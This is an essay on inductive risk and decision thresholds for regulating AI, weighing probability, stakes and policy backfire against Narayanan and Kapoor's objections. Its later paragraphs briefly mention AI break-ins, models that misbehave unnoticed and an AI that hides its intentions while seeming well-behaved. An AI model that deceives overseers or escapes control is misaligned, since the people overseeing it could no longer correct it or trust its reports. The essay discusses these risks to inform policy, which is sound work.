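In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid considering how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. For example, they should require more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

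The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a criminal jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, cautions that this threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, since the ratio also depends on factors such as how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes the opposite policy in emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

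Douglas shows that the same choice arises even when scientists record data. In a 1978 study, researchers exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Counting too many doubtful cases as cancer leads to needless regulation, and counting too few leaves people exposed. Investigators who have to label an ambiguous AI break-in as an accident or misbehaviour face a similar choice.

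One objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decisions to politicians. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Wavell objects that Rudner's argument holds for practical purposes but not for the pure advancement of knowledge. Even if Wavell is right, the argument still covers advice to governments, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for such advice.

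How much harm a mistake would do should affect how much evidence people require before they act, but it should not change their estimate of the probability. If a forecaster believes that the risk of extinction is 1% but reports 5% because extinction would be so terrible, policymakers will count the stakes twice, because they also consider how bad extinction would be when they decide what to do.

### A threshold for action

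A simple rule combines the probability with the stakes. A policy is worth adopting if

probability of harm × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a policy costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the policy would halve the risk. It is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. Someone can therefore be 99% sure that AI will stay controllable and still have good reason to support the policy.

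Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intervention has risks of its own, and in 2024 they wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. The rule can include this. If the policy itself adds some risk of catastrophe, the threshold becomes

(cost + added risk × loss) ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

The table applies this to five policies, with invented figures and a loss of 1,000 in each case.

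| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Risk added | Worth adopting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.05 | 5% | None | 0.1% |
| Licensing that works well | 1 | 50% | None | 0.2% |
| Licensing that also weakens society's defences | 1 | 50% | 0.1 points | 0.4% |
| Licensing that only gains a few months | 1 | 5% | None | 2% |
| A halt to development | 20 | 80% | 0.5 points | 3.1% |

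In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. With these figures, the superforecasters' estimate would justify licensing that works well, but not licensing that adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk. The AI experts' estimate would justify every policy except the halt. A dispute about whether to license AI may therefore be mostly about whether licensing works, even if it seems to be about whether AI is dangerous.

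The rule has to use the probability that applies if nobody adopts the policy. A reader of the 2024 essay explained why in a comment, using the example of an asteroid. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, forecasters will put the chance of a collision near zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. People who publish estimates of AI risk rarely make clear which future safety measures they are assuming.

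Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. If the loss were a million units instead of 1,000, the threshold for licensing that works well would fall to 0.0002%, and almost any worry would justify licensing. But a larger loss also increases the expected harm from any risk the policy adds. If licensing halves the original risk but adds 0.1 percentage points of new risk, the threshold never falls below 0.2%, however large the loss. People who care most about extinction therefore have the most reason to check that a restriction won't backfire.

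### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that nobody knows the probability well enough to use such a rule. They argue that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no theory of AI to calculate from, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. That leaves judgement, and estimates based on judgement vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts and the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

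They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, they estimate, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that the other is better. That number comes from comparing total scores across both likely and unlikely events. An evaluator who looked only at rare events would need far fewer forecasts. By the rule of three, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events is probably exaggerating if none of them happens. But this test can't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI.

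*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024), a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends using probabilities for such events, partly because they make it possible to hold forecasters to account. More basically, a government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to require licences for AI. If it declines because the risk is too uncertain, it makes the same decision as a government that is confident the risk is below the threshold, and it faces the same consequences if that decision is wrong.

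Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it small, either. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million, but gives a 10% chance that it is 5%, should act on an overall risk of about 0.5%. That is above the threshold for both kinds of licensing that halve the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a 0.5% estimate based on guesswork deserves less weight than one based on accident records. Many people would likewise rather bet on an urn from which they have seen a million draws than on one they know nothing about. But here both options resemble the unknown urn, since nobody has reliable figures for what happens if AI development continues or if governments restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is an estimate of the kind they distrust, as readers of their essay soon noticed.

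"AI as Normal Technology" proposes policies that help across a range of risk estimates and are beneficial on balance even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are worth adopting first. But requiring every policy to be beneficial even if the risk is negligible would rule out most precautions, because even a smoke alarm is a waste of money in a house that never catches fire. A policy that looks slightly wasteful if the risk is negligible may be very valuable if the risk is 3%.

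Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reason to wait when they distinguish uncertainty that more research could resolve from uncertainty that would mostly remain. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative in a similar sense, because the true risk may be zero and research might show this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* considers the risk closer to that of nuclear war, where more observation would do little to resolve the uncertainty. Waiting makes sense if research is likely to give an answer before the danger arrives. The astronomers knew they had seven years before the possible impact, but nobody knows how long there is to study AI.

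### Few early tests for a single catastrophe

Researchers can check a forecast of gradual change against new figures every year, but they have no comparable series of results for a warning about a single catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present AI, not the systems people worry about.

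This means that people who warn of catastrophe don't have to produce an example of one. Rudner asked how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had to be that the bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could not reasonably have required a demonstration first. Similarly, no one has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk from thousands of small impacts and from the effects of nuclear tests.

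The difficulty of testing a claim is not evidence that it is true, so people who predict catastrophe from AI still have to name the steps that would lead to it and say how likely each one is. They also can't count only the results that favour their view. If a break-in by an AI raises someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, a year in which investigators look for break-ins and find none has to lower it, at least a little.

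Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim about control has the same weakness. People could keep control of AI for thirty years and lose it in the thirty-first. Aijaz and colleagues think that anyone who makes a claim no evidence could refute, such as a conspiracy theory, should have to argue for it first, because trying to refute it would waste everyone's time. This applies equally to people who say that a well-behaved AI is only hiding its intentions and people who say after every failure that a better check would have kept the AI under control.

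AI companies, rather than either camp, have most of the evidence that could settle these questions. They know how much of their research AI does, how often their models misbehave and how long the misbehavior goes unnoticed. *Understanding Evidence* (2018) explains that courts normally don't make people prove facts that only their opponent knows. Tax authorities follow similar reasoning when they ask taxpayers to document their own income. AI companies should therefore have to produce this evidence, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.
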